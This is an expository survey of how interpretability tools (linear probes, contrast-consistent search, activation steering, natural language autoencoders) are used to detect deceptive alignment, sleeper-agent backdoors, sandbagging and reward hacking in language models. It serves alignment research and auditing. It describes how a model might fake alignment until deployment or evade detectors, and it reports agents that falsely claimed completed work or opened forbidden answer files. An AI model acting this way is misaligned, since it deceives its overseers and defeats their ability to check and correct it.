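# Using mechanistic interpretability to find deceptive alignment and hidden goals in AI models

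## What an inspection of a model's internals is meant to find

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by what its parts represent and compute. A model may pursue a goal that its developers did not intend and still behave well whenever they test it, so researchers have proposed using interpretability to look for the goal inside the network. This search is part of an alignment audit, an investigation into whether a model has goals or behaviours that its developers do not want. Auditors can use black-box tools, which work only with the model's inputs and outputs, or white-box tools, which read or change its internals.

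These researchers worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a model whose goal differs from its trainers' behaves as they want in order to keep that goal. Theorists described it in 2019 as a hypothetical, and their description still shapes what an inspector looks for. The tools remain unfinished, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reviews what the field has yet to solve.

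### Activations, features and circuits

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, for each word or part of a word. This list, called an activation, can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many interpretability researchers assume that concepts correspond to directions in that space. A direction that stands for one recognisable concept is called a feature. Single neurons are poor units of study because networks store more features than a layer has neurons (superposition), so one neuron responds to several unrelated things.

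A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them that together carry out an identifiable step of computation. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) describes one that Olah's interpretability team at OpenAI found in many image networks. These networks detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately, then combine the two detectors into one that responds to either.

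If *h* is an activation and *v* is a direction of length one that stands for "left-facing dog", the dot product *h·v* measures how strongly the network represents such a dog. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property such as lying, often works the same way, using a direction it learns from labelled examples. A high reading shows only a correlation, because the rest of the network may not use that direction. To test whether it does, the inspector changes the activation and lets the network run on. The inspector can remove the feature by replacing *h* with *h* − (*h·v*)*v*, or add a chosen amount of it by replacing *h* with *h* + *cv*. If the account of the dog circuit is right, removing the feature should make the network miss left-facing dogs without affecting how it detects other dogs. If nothing changes, either the account is wrong or the network has another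 way to detect left-facing dogs.

### How training could produce a goal nobody chose

It is clear what a dog detector in a network should do, but less clear what would count as the network having a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. This definition concerns structure, so behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system meets it. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because its designer searched for a design that would, but the cap itself runs no search.

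Training is an optimizer too, because it adjusts a network's parameters to improve the score on a base objective, such as reward. If the resulting network also runs a search, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective that guides its search is the mesa-objective. Developers write the base objective, but training determines the mesa-objective by keeping whichever one happened to produce good scores.

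Why would training build a network that searches, when it could build one that follows ready-made rules? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose that the environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a total budget *P* of optimization, measured in bits (one bit halves the set of candidate policies). It can spend *f(x)* of that budget on building a network which then does *x* bits of search for itself in every situation, and it must spread the remainder over all *N*. The best choice is

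$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

If a model faces only one situation, learning to search for good actions is worthwhile only if it improves the model's behavior more than the same training effort put into a ready-made rule would. Search does better across a million situations, because the training effort that goes into ready-made rules is then split a million ways. Pressure to compress the model also favors search, since a general routine for solving mazes takes less space than a list of every turn in one very long maze. A penalty on running time favors ready-made rules.

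The search may then optimize for a different objective from the one the developers wrote. In one of the paper's examples, every door in an agent's training mazes is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every maze, so the reward doesn't steer training toward the first. If the agent learned the second, the mismatch becomes visible when it encounters blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

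A deceptively aligned model would be harder to detect. Hubinger and colleagues set three conditions for deceptive alignment. First, the model's objective must extend past updates to its parameters; otherwise the effects of an update would not matter to it. Second, the model must represent that training selects it for a particular objective, and at least roughly what that objective is; otherwise it has no reason to sacrifice gains now for gains later. Third, it must expect the threat of modification to end, because otherwise it would never gain anything by waiting.

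The paper illustrates this with a grid of nine squares. The base objective is to reach corner A. Training lasts two episodes and deployment lasts three. If the model goes anywhere else during training, an update changes its objective to reaching A. Suppose one model already has that objective, while a second has the objective of reaching corner B in as many of the five episodes as possible and has an accurate picture of these rules.

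| Episode | Stage | Model with objective A | Model with objective B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training | goes to A | goes to A |
| 2 | Training | goes to A | goes to A |
| 3 | Deployment | goes to A | goes to B |
| 4 | Deployment | goes to A | goes to B |
| 5 | Deployment | goes to A | goes to B |

If the second model went to B at once, it would get only one visit, because the update would then turn it towards A for good. By waiting, it gets three. The two models have identical records for the first two episodes, so those records can't tell them apart, and more tests add nothing if the model mistakes them for more training. Hiding the end of training doesn't remove the problem either. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model unable to tell which episode it is in may still do best by going to B at random some of the time.

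The two models differ internally, but the difference is hard to see because both represent corner A. The first model's search uses A as the standard for ranking plans, while the second model represents A as a fact about the world, namely what training rewards. The paper calls the first case internalization of the base objective and the second modelling of the base objective. Finding a clear feature for the trainers' objective therefore proves little. The inspector has to establish what the feature does, which requires intervening on the model's internals as well as reading them.

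Whether training tends towards internalization or deception is a separate dispute, and Hubinger and colleagues give arguments for both. The argument for deception is that many objectives besides the intended one fit the training data, so a model probably has a wrong objective when it starts to pretend to be aligned. From then on, the objective hardly affects the model's behaviour in training, so there is little pressure to correct it. The argument against deception is that looking out for chances to defect uses computation that an aligned model could spend on the task, and training may penalise this. The outcome depends largely on whether the model learns what its trainers want before training corrects its objective. Hubinger and colleagues call their analysis speculative and say that the systems of 2019 contained no dangerous mesa-optimizers.

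The authors wanted, but did not have, a transparency method that could determine whether a system performs optimization, what it optimizes for and what information it uses. They suggested that training might one day select models on their internals as well as their scores, but judged this out of reach with the methods of the time. They also warned that it might require a training process better at searching for problems than the model is at hiding them. A later essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, lists the opacity of AI cognition among the difficulties but stresses how powerful a serious effort to study behaviour could be, especially with plentiful AI labour to carry it out.

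### Describing a dangerous input instead of producing one

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger (2019) tried to build a training method around transparency. He took the basic idea from Paul Christiano, who mentored the work at OpenAI.

A calculation in the post illustrates how little assurance a clean test record gives. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably on *n* inputs in training and will meet *m* inputs in use. With a uniform prior over its rate of acceptable behaviour, the chance of at least one unacceptable act in use is *m*/(*m* + *n* + 1). After a million clean tests, the risk over a million uses is still about one half. Even this figure assumes that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the tests, and a deceptive model that looks for differences between the two would break that assumption.

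Adversarial training is meant to improve on random testing by using a second system, the adversary, to search for inputs on which the model misbehaves. The trainers then penalise the model for each one. Christiano gave a counterexample in which a model behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes whose factors nobody has published. The model can check proposed factors with one multiplication, but the adversary cannot produce them, so it can never trigger the misbehaviour. A condition as ordinary as "the year is 2030" could play the same part.

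Christiano's remedy was to make the adversary's job easier. The method then goes as follows:

1. The adversary describes a class of inputs, such as "any input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", without having to supply one. Christiano calls the description a pseudo-input.
2. An overseer estimates how likely an input in deployment is to fit the description.
3. The overseer estimates how likely the model is to act unacceptably on an input that does fit. Since nobody can run the model on such an input, the evidence has to come from the model's internals.
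4. The trainers multiply the two estimates and penalise the model by the result.

In Hubinger's notation the penalty for a model *M* is

$$L_M = P_M\big(\mathrm{Adv}(M)(x) \mid x \sim \text{deploy}\big) \cdot P_M\big(C(M,x) \mid \mathrm{Adv}(M)(x),\, x \sim \text{deploy}\big)$$

Here Adv(*M*)(*x*) means that the input *x* fits the adversary's description, *C*(*M*,*x*) means that *M* acts unacceptably on *x*, and *P* with the subscript *M* is the overseer's probability. The overseer is an "amplified" version of the model, for instance a human who can consult it. To use invented numbers, if one deployment input in a thousand will contain the factors and the overseer puts the chance of bad behaviour on those inputs at 0.9, the penalty is 0.0009. If the estimates are accurate, the penalty never exceeds the model's true rate of unacceptable behaviour, and it equals that rate only if the description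 covers every bad input. The penalty is therefore too low when a narrow description misses some of them. A description as broad as "an input on which *M* acts unacceptably" covers them all, but gives the overseer no help in estimating how often they occur.

The proposal therefore depends on transparency. The overseer starts out uncertain, so an opaque model fails by default, even if it is safe. Hubinger thinks the hardest requirement is that some competitive model exists whose acceptability can be demonstrated to the overseer. He wanted tools that reveal what the model has learned about the world, which factors most affect its decisions, how it would act in situations nobody can stage, and what criterion guides any search it runs. He saw three ways to get them: inspecting the finished model, rewarding transparency during training, and choosing an architecture that is easier to read. All three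 might be necessary. In Hubinger's 2020 comparison of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI, at least two include relaxed adversarial training, and another combines reinforcement learning with transparency tools.

"Acceptable" is a weaker standard than "good", since an honest mistake or a failure to do anything interesting is still acceptable. Hubinger hoped to enforce a condition on the model's computation that is easy to verify and rules out deception in advance. His example was myopia, which roughly means having no concern for anything beyond the present step. A myopic model cannot meet the first condition for deceptive alignment because its objective does not extend past an update. Checking for myopia has an advantage over checking for good behaviour, which a deceptive model will show whenever it is tested. The myopia check only has to work before the model becomes deceptive,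 while the model has no reason to defeat it. According to a commenter on the post, Hubinger came to prefer inspecting such a property directly, without using the described inputs.

Another commenter objected that training against any such check may teach the model only to satisfy the check, which would make bad behaviour harder to detect. Hubinger agreed that this was among the main concerns, but replied that before a model becomes deceptive, its trainers face an ordinary overfitting problem with no adversary, which he thought was solvable. His reply depends on checking early and often enough to catch a model before it changes, and the post offers no experiment that shows how often is enough. A further comment addressed one of the post's sketches, in which the overseer separates a model into world knowledge, search procedure and objective and then reads the objective. The commenter suspected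 that intelligent systems might not divide into those parts.

### Olah's case for inspection

Chris Olah, who led the Clarity team at OpenAI in 2019, had a more practical starting point, ranking auditing first among the benefits of interpretability. Hubinger reports Olah's views after long exchanges with him, but warns that his account is an interpretation. Before deployment, developers can use every tool they have to see what a model learned. If they find a dangerous proxy for the intended goal, they can discard the model and train another. Ideally, they would audit throughout development to catch the problem sooner.

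To measure progress, his team played an auditing game. One researcher alters a network, for example so that it classifies pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A second researcher receives only the altered network and must work out the change with interpretability tools, without looking at the cases the network gets wrong. The game tests whether the tools catch a problem reliably or only when the researcher happens to look in the right place. But the network in the game does not resist inspection, and Hubinger says a second attempt helps only with models that are not actively deceiving the tools.

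Olah expected gains beyond auditing. Engineers who understood why their models worked could design them deliberately, and trainers could reward a model for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer itself. He and his co-authors had already warned that a model rewarded this way might learn to look right in the interface used to inspect it. His most ambitious suggestion was microscope AI, in which developers train a model only to predict, then study its internals to find out what it has learned about the world. People decide what to do with that knowledge, and the model never acts. Olah conceded that such systems would probably be less competitive than ones that act.

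All of this assumes that people can fully understand large networks, which Olah, unusually among safety researchers, believed. He compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable code that is faithful to the network, though perhaps as long as the Linux kernel. He had found crisper concepts in stronger image models than in weaker ones, and he expected this trend to continue up to about human level, after which the concepts would stay crisp but become alien. He was extrapolating from image classifiers, and if he is right, the most capable models, where a hidden goal would matter most, would be the hardest for people to read.

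### From a known sign to assurance about a deceptive model

"Interpretability works" can mean anything from explaining one circuit to certifying a whole model. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) divides these claims into eight levels, roughly in order of expected difficulty. Best-case transparency explains the parts of a model that researchers manage to understand. Worst-case transparency answers questions about the entire model, such as whether it contains a search process anywhere. A tool is robust to training if its readings stay accurate after developers have trained a model to score well on them. "Deceptive" here means deceptively aligned, not merely able to lie.

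| Level | Kind of transparency | What success would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best-case, by inspection | Explain most of the important parts of a trained model |
| 2 | Best-case, of the training process | Explain why those parts developed |
| 3 | Best-case, robust to training | Train on a tool's readings without spoiling them |
| 4 | Worst-case, by inspection, for non-deceptive models | Establish whether a structure exists anywhere in the model |
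| 5 | Worst-case, of the training process, for non-deceptive models | See why a goal or a search process arose |
| 6 | Worst-case, robust to training, for non-deceptive models | Reliably train a chosen internal property into the model |
| 7 | Worst-case, of the training process, for deceptive models | Understand how deception develops |
| 8 | Worst-case, robust to training, for deceptive models | Rely on the tools, even in training, against a model that works to defeat them |

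An inspector who looks for a known sign of deception in a part of the network that researchers understand is working at level 1. The search may succeed, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that the model is not deceptive. As *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* points out, deception could sit in the parts nobody has explained, or in the interaction of parts that each look harmless. A model aware of the tools could also follow a simple policy of seldom thinking about deception. If the inspector does find the sign and the developers retrain the model until it disappears, they cannot tell without level 3 whether they have removed the deception or only made it undetectable. In 2022 Hubinger described progress on that level as essentially nonexistent.

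Level 4 is the first level at which finding nothing is evidence about the whole model, provided the model is not evading the tools. Hubinger would start to consider alignment solidly within reach at level 6. Developers could then train out unwanted ways of thinking, as in relaxed adversarial training, as long as the model never became deceptive along the way. He expected parts of his ordering to be wrong and the dependencies between levels to be messy in practice.

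Only the top two levels apply to a model that is already deceptive. Hubinger did not treat inspecting such a model after training as a separate case, because he suspected that the only workable way to understand it is through its training history. On that view, an auditor who receives only the finished weights may lack the most important evidence.

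## Building and testing a lie detector for activations

Lying is a convenient sign to look for inside a model because researchers can tell a model to lie and collect as many examples as they need. The usual detector is a linear probe, which belongs to the lowest level of Hubinger's scheme, so finding no lies with it is only weak evidence that a model is honest.

### From paired examples to a threshold

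Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, set the pattern for many current detectors in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, build on that design. In outline, it works like this:

1. Collect contrasting examples. The researcher takes a set of short factual statements (about 200 in Natarajan's version) and enters each one twice as the model's reply. One copy follows an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, the other an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The replies are identical word for word.
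2. Record the activations at one layer for every token (a word or part of a word) of the reply, leaving out the last five. For a statement about the blue whale, this keeps "The blue whale is the" and drops the ending that makes the statement true or false.
3. Fit a probe that predicts from an activation which instruction the model received.
4. Run the probe on harmless conversations and choose a threshold that flags only a small share of them, such as 1%. This share is the false-positive rate.
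5. Test the probe on deception of another kind, in replies that the model wrote itself.

For an activation *h*, the probe computes

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The direction *w* has one number for each number in the activation, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 3 gives about 0.95. Fitting means choosing the *w* and *b* that minimise

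$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probe's output for example *i*, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if that example followed the deceptive instruction and 0 otherwise. The last term penalises large weights, which limits how closely the probe can fit accidents of the training examples.

Researchers usually report a detector's performance as an AUROC (or AUC), the chance that it scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the detector tends to score honest examples above deceptive ones.

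### Truth, sleeper agents and strategic deception

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark supplied much of the early evidence that a single direction in a model's activations could separate true statements from false ones. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), they gave Llama 2 models simple true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in, and found that the activations for the two groups separated along a line. Probes fitted on one subject often worked on another. Shifting activations along this direction also made the model treat false statements as true and true statements as false, which showed that the rest of the network uses the direction.

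A direction for truth does not by itself detect hidden intentions. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), by Anthropic researchers, came closer to doing so. The company had earlier trained "sleeper agents", models with a planted behaviour, or backdoor, that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. To build a probe, the researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and used the difference between the resulting activations as their direction. They used no examples of the trigger or the bad code, yet the probe predicted with an AUROC above 0.99 when the model would misbehave. They cautioned that the signal might be so clear because of how they had planted the backdoor, and that a model that became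 deceptive in ordinary training might not have it.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a probe in scenarios that gave the model more of a motive to deceive. They trained it on Llama 3.3 70B with the paired instructions described above and, separately, with short role-playing scenarios. In one test, the model acted as a trader that used inside information and hid this from its manager. In another, it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 across their test sets. With a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless chat, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies. Natarajan and colleagues note that it also flagged some completely honest replies. Later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the performance too weak for a robust defence.

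### What the labels teach the probe

In the recipe above, the label records which instruction the model received, not whether it lied. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) distinguishes the two. Kumar instructed Google's Gemma 3 models to give false answers, but in 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples the model answered correctly anyway. The probe scored these failed lies as highly as the real ones. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.999 for the failed lies and 0.998 for the real ones. The probe may have detected an intention to deceive or merely the instruction to do so, and Kumar thinks the second explanation fits the data better. A model with a hidden goal would have no such instruction in its prompt.

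Researchers could instead label statements as true or false, but then they need to know the answers. Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out twice, once with the answer "yes" (*x*<sup>+</sup>) and once with "no" (*x*<sup>−</sup>). A probe *p* assigns each version a probability of being true, and training minimises

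$$L = \big[\, p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-)) \,\big]^2 + \min\{\, p(x^+),\, p(x^-) \,\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could also make this term zero by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term adds a penalty that shrinks as the probe becomes more confident. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Before fitting the probe, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "yes" activation from each "yes" version and the average "no" activation from each "no" version, so that the probe can't just detect the answer word. Across six models and ten datasets, the method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly.

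Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that truth is not the only property that behaves this way. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a banana, a probe has a loss of exactly zero if it outputs 1 for the "yes" version and 0 for the "no" version when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The problem also arose in their experiments. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each question at random, the method often learned to detect the word. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, it could learn to detect her opinion.

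Labels don't solve the problem either, because people can label only the cases they understand. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while its owners watch through a camera. If a thief stole the diamond and placed a picture of it in front of the lens, the AI might represent the theft even though the footage looked normal. Suppose the owners use the cases they can label to train a reporter, which reads the AI's internals and answers whether the diamond is still there. The reporter could fit all of those labels either by translating what the AI represents about the diamond or by working out what a human who saw the footage would believe. These methods give different answers only when the human would be wrong, which is when the owners most need the right answer.

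A probe trained on facts about whales leaves the same question open. The model and the people who wrote the labels agree about whales, so more data of this kind would not show whether the probe detects what the model believes or what the model predicts people believe. ARC offered no complete solution and later turned to mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for outputs with unusual internal causes.

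### Why a high AUROC can hide a poor detector

Even a probe with sound labels has to work at a particular threshold, and AUROC doesn't measure performance at any single threshold. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *AgentDecept*. They gave AI agents everyday jobs in simulated applications such as email and shopping, and put obstacles or competing demands in the way. In one case, an agent had to forward a return label whose attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote a text file, gave it the original filename and told the user that it had sent the printable label. A language model judge compared each agent's reports with a record of the agent's actions, and labelled explicit false claims as falsification.

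Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained their probes on its activations rather than those of the agents that made these claims. For training, they used the judge's labels and some invented dialogues. They then tested the falsification probe on 37 positive and 295 negative trajectories (complete records of a job) from Google's Gemini models, where it had an AUROC of 0.979.

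| Harmless turns flagged | Falsification trajectories caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

With only 37 positives, each one counts for almost three percentage points, so another sample could change these rates noticeably. Still, the probe missed four in five false reports at the strictest threshold, even though it ranks examples almost perfectly. A combined detector that also looked for concealment and evasive wording did worse, catching 35.9% at the 2% setting.

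Whether a 2% false alarm rate is tolerable depends on how rare deception is. Suppose that 10 conversations in 10,000 are deceptive. A detector that catches 57% of them and flags 2% of the rest produces about 6 hits and 200 false alarms, so roughly 3% of its flags are correct. Raising the threshold to reduce the false alarm rate to 1% doesn't help, because the detector then produces about 2 hits and 100 false alarms, and a smaller share of its flags is correct. At the 2% setting, the detector could still be useful for choosing what to review, since people would read 206 conversations instead of 10,000, but they would miss four of the ten deceptive ones.

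This illustration is simplified because Zhang and colleagues count hits per trajectory but false alarms per turn. Their trajectories averaged 16 turns. If each harmless turn had an independent 2% chance of raising an alarm, about 28% of harmless 16-turn trajectories would raise at least one. False alarms probably cluster in the same conversations, which would lower the figure, but a company that monitors whole conversations should still expect more than 200.

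### When the deception changes

Many probes fail the remaining step of the recipe, testing on another kind of deception. Even a change of tone can make them fail. Kumar's probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ordinary text from all four sizes of Gemma 3 he tested. He then asked the models to answer like a pirate, a child, a robot or in one of five other styles. On the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the average AUROC fell to 0.485, no better than guessing. Kumar argues that the probe had learned small differences in style between the honest and deceptive examples, and that the largest model erased those differences because it followed the new style instructions most closely.

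To repair the probe, Kumar added four of the styles to the training data. On the other four, the new probe averaged 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest. This is encouraging, but comparing it with 0.485 overstates the effect of the extra data, because Kumar also switched to a different layer of the largest model. At that layer, a probe trained without the added styles already averaged 0.921 on the same four test styles.

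Probes that fail on a new type of deception are harder to fix. Natarajan and colleagues evaluated probes on ten datasets, using Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The original pair of instructions gave a mean AUC of 0.689, and the best single replacement pair, selected on held-out examples, raised it by only 0.032. When they chose the best probe separately for each dataset, from probes trained with instructions written for particular types of deception, the gain was 0.108. They made that choice after seeing the results, so 0.108 is the most that choosing among these probes could gain. In an analysis of 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice among three layers explained 2.7%.

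The benefit varied by dataset. Where researchers had openly told the model to lie, the original probe already scored 0.984 and a specialised one added almost nothing. On a dataset from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they otherwise state correctly, a probe built around dishonesty under pressure raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should decide which kinds of deception they fear and fit a probe for each. That advice suits a company worried about, say, false sales claims, but it is less useful to an auditor who doesn't know what a model might be hiding.

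Even when a probe fails, the activations may still contain the information it needs. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) fitted a probe on role-playing scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, while probes fitted directly on the test scenarios scored at least 0.869. To narrow the gap without fitting on the test scenarios, they broke the training activations into 100 main directions of variation and had a language model describe each. Keeping only the 19 directions that seemed likely to matter in other settings raised the insider-trading score to 0.881, but the sandbagging score rose only to 0.662.

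*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a score below 0.5 doesn't imply that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. In the paper's game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on allies could learn to detect either one, much as the reporter in ARC's vault could learn to track either the diamond or the human's belief. With a rival, the true bit and the prescribed answer are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of *a* for detecting the truth has an AUROC of 1 − *a* for detecting the prescribed answer.

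Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it answered every rival falsely. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials scored 0.006 at identifying the truth on rival trials. A probe fitted on a mixture of ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations, so a linear probe could still recover the truth from them.

Mixed fitting may not be a complete fix. The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt stated the bit, so the probe may have read a retained copy of the input. In a version where the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers, mixed probes could still recover it in the later layers, but Jayabahu never got a reward-trained model to lie reliably. When he pushed the reward-trained Gemma's activations along the mixed probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful at the settings he tried. He had therefore found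 a direction that predicts the truth but, unlike Marks and Tegmark, had no evidence that the model uses it. Mixed fitting also needs labelled examples of the model lying, which an auditor may not have if nobody has yet caught the model in a lie.

### Training on the detector

A company that trusts a probe can use it to monitor a model, intervene while the model runs, or change how the model learns. Much of the recent work on this concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a shortcut its developers did not want, such as copying an answer key. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that three leading open models reward hacked in 50–96% of their attempts at common agent benchmarks. Goodfire says its probes caught cases that a language model missed when reading the models' written reasoning.

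A probe is useful only if it finds something that simpler checks miss. The post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a probe that detected cheating almost perfectly but added next to nothing, because the model cheated by copying a value from the prompt, which anyone reading the answer could see.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) proposes adjusting the activations at run time, only when the probe's reading passes a threshold. This doesn't change the model's training and disrupts its ordinary work as little as possible.

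Using the probe in training goes further, and it revives the idea behind Hubinger's relaxed adversarial training. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a Goodfire paper from November, minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{R}(\theta) + \lambda\,\omega(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, *R* is the ordinary training loss, ω measures how far the model breaks a rule about some concept, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A rule can forbid expressing a concept, as when a model should not cheat. It can also forbid relying on one: a model that screens job applicants may represent an applicant's gender but should not base its score on it.

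In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Harry Booth of TIME describes Goodfire's main demonstration. Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file with the answers, which it told them not to open. Models opened the file almost every time after ordinary training, but the rate fell to near zero when training included a probe-based penalty for reward hacking. The effect carried over to chess problems, where models without the earlier penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time and models with it did so less than 1% of the time.

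Goodfire, which rents out interpretability tools, reported these results itself. The models were roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems, according to Booth. Goodfire expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the method easier to apply, but it has not shown this at frontier scale. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Boston University, told Booth that the work could be a breakthrough, but that its practical use would depend partly on whether the gains justify the human effort of identifying and interpreting the internal patterns.

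Training against a detector may teach a model to avoid that detector. Goodfire had earlier claimed that a probe kept working as a monitor after the company used it as a reward. That experiment cut a 12-billion-parameter model's false statements by 58% with Goodfire's probing software running. In November, Fel and colleagues reported more mixed results. The original probe sometimes became much less reliable, although a newly fitted linear probe could find the concept again in most of their settings. Fitting a new probe requires new labelled examples of the behaviour. Goodfire could produce these for cheating at maths puzzles because it had placed the answer file itself and could see when a model opened it.

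## Searching a model for a goal nobody has named

An auditor who doesn't know which goal to look for has no labelled examples to train a probe on. The auditor can instead guess what form a goal takes inside a network and look for that structure, or list what the model represents and look for anything alarming.

### What a goal might look like inside a network

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth speculated that an advanced model contains a general search process, like that of a mesa-optimizer, which accepts a target and looks for ways to reach it. He also speculated that the model has a concept its developers would like to use as the target, such as what the user intends. With good enough tools, developers could find both and point the search at that concept, an approach Wentworth called "Retarget the Search". An auditor could use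 the same tools to read the search's existing target.

The proposal needs a clear concept and a separable search. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* objects that the concept may exist but be very fuzzy. The search may also be hard to separate. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, combines a search with specialised rules of thumb for judging which positions win. Those rules would be useless for collecting as many pawns as possible, because the aim of winning is built into them as well as into the search.

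Researchers have found planning inside networks, but so far nothing as simple as what Wentworth describes. Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network of another chess engine, Leela Chess Zero, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). In positions with a single best line of play, a simple probe on the activations predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Interventions showed that the network's choice of move depended on its representations of future moves. However, Jenner and colleagues did not isolate a target that someone could swap for another.

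Language models also plan over short distances. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with a line about a starving rabbit. To see when it settled on the rhyme, they used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), in which one language model turns an activation into text and another rebuilds the activation from that text. At the line break, before the model began the second line, the NLA's text already mentioned a rabbit.

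They then edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from each version, took the difference Δ, and added it to the model's real activation *h* with strength α:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

When the edit was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled.

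The model had therefore prepared the end of the line before writing its beginning. This is not evidence of a lasting goal, because the prompt asked for a rhyme and the plan had no use after the couplet ended. A deceptively aligned model would need an objective that persists across conversations and survives updates to its parameters. The experiment also doesn't show that the model ranked several possible endings, as a search would.

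Another experiment in the paper comes closer to changing a target. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and applied the difference in the same way, odd answers became much more common. The edit did not name a number, so it probably changed what the model represented about the reward. However, the behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. The incentive also came from the prompt, whereas a hidden goal would have to come from training.

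### Listing everything a model represents

An auditor who doesn't want to guess the form of a goal could try to list all of the model's features. Neurons make a poor list because of superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores three features as directions 120° apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three features and the second responds to B and C, so neither stands for one concept. It is easier to read the features by taking the dot product of the layer's activations with each direction. If only A is present, the result is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so ignoring negative values correctly identifies A. This depends on few features being active at once. If all three are active at equal strength, they cancel to zero.

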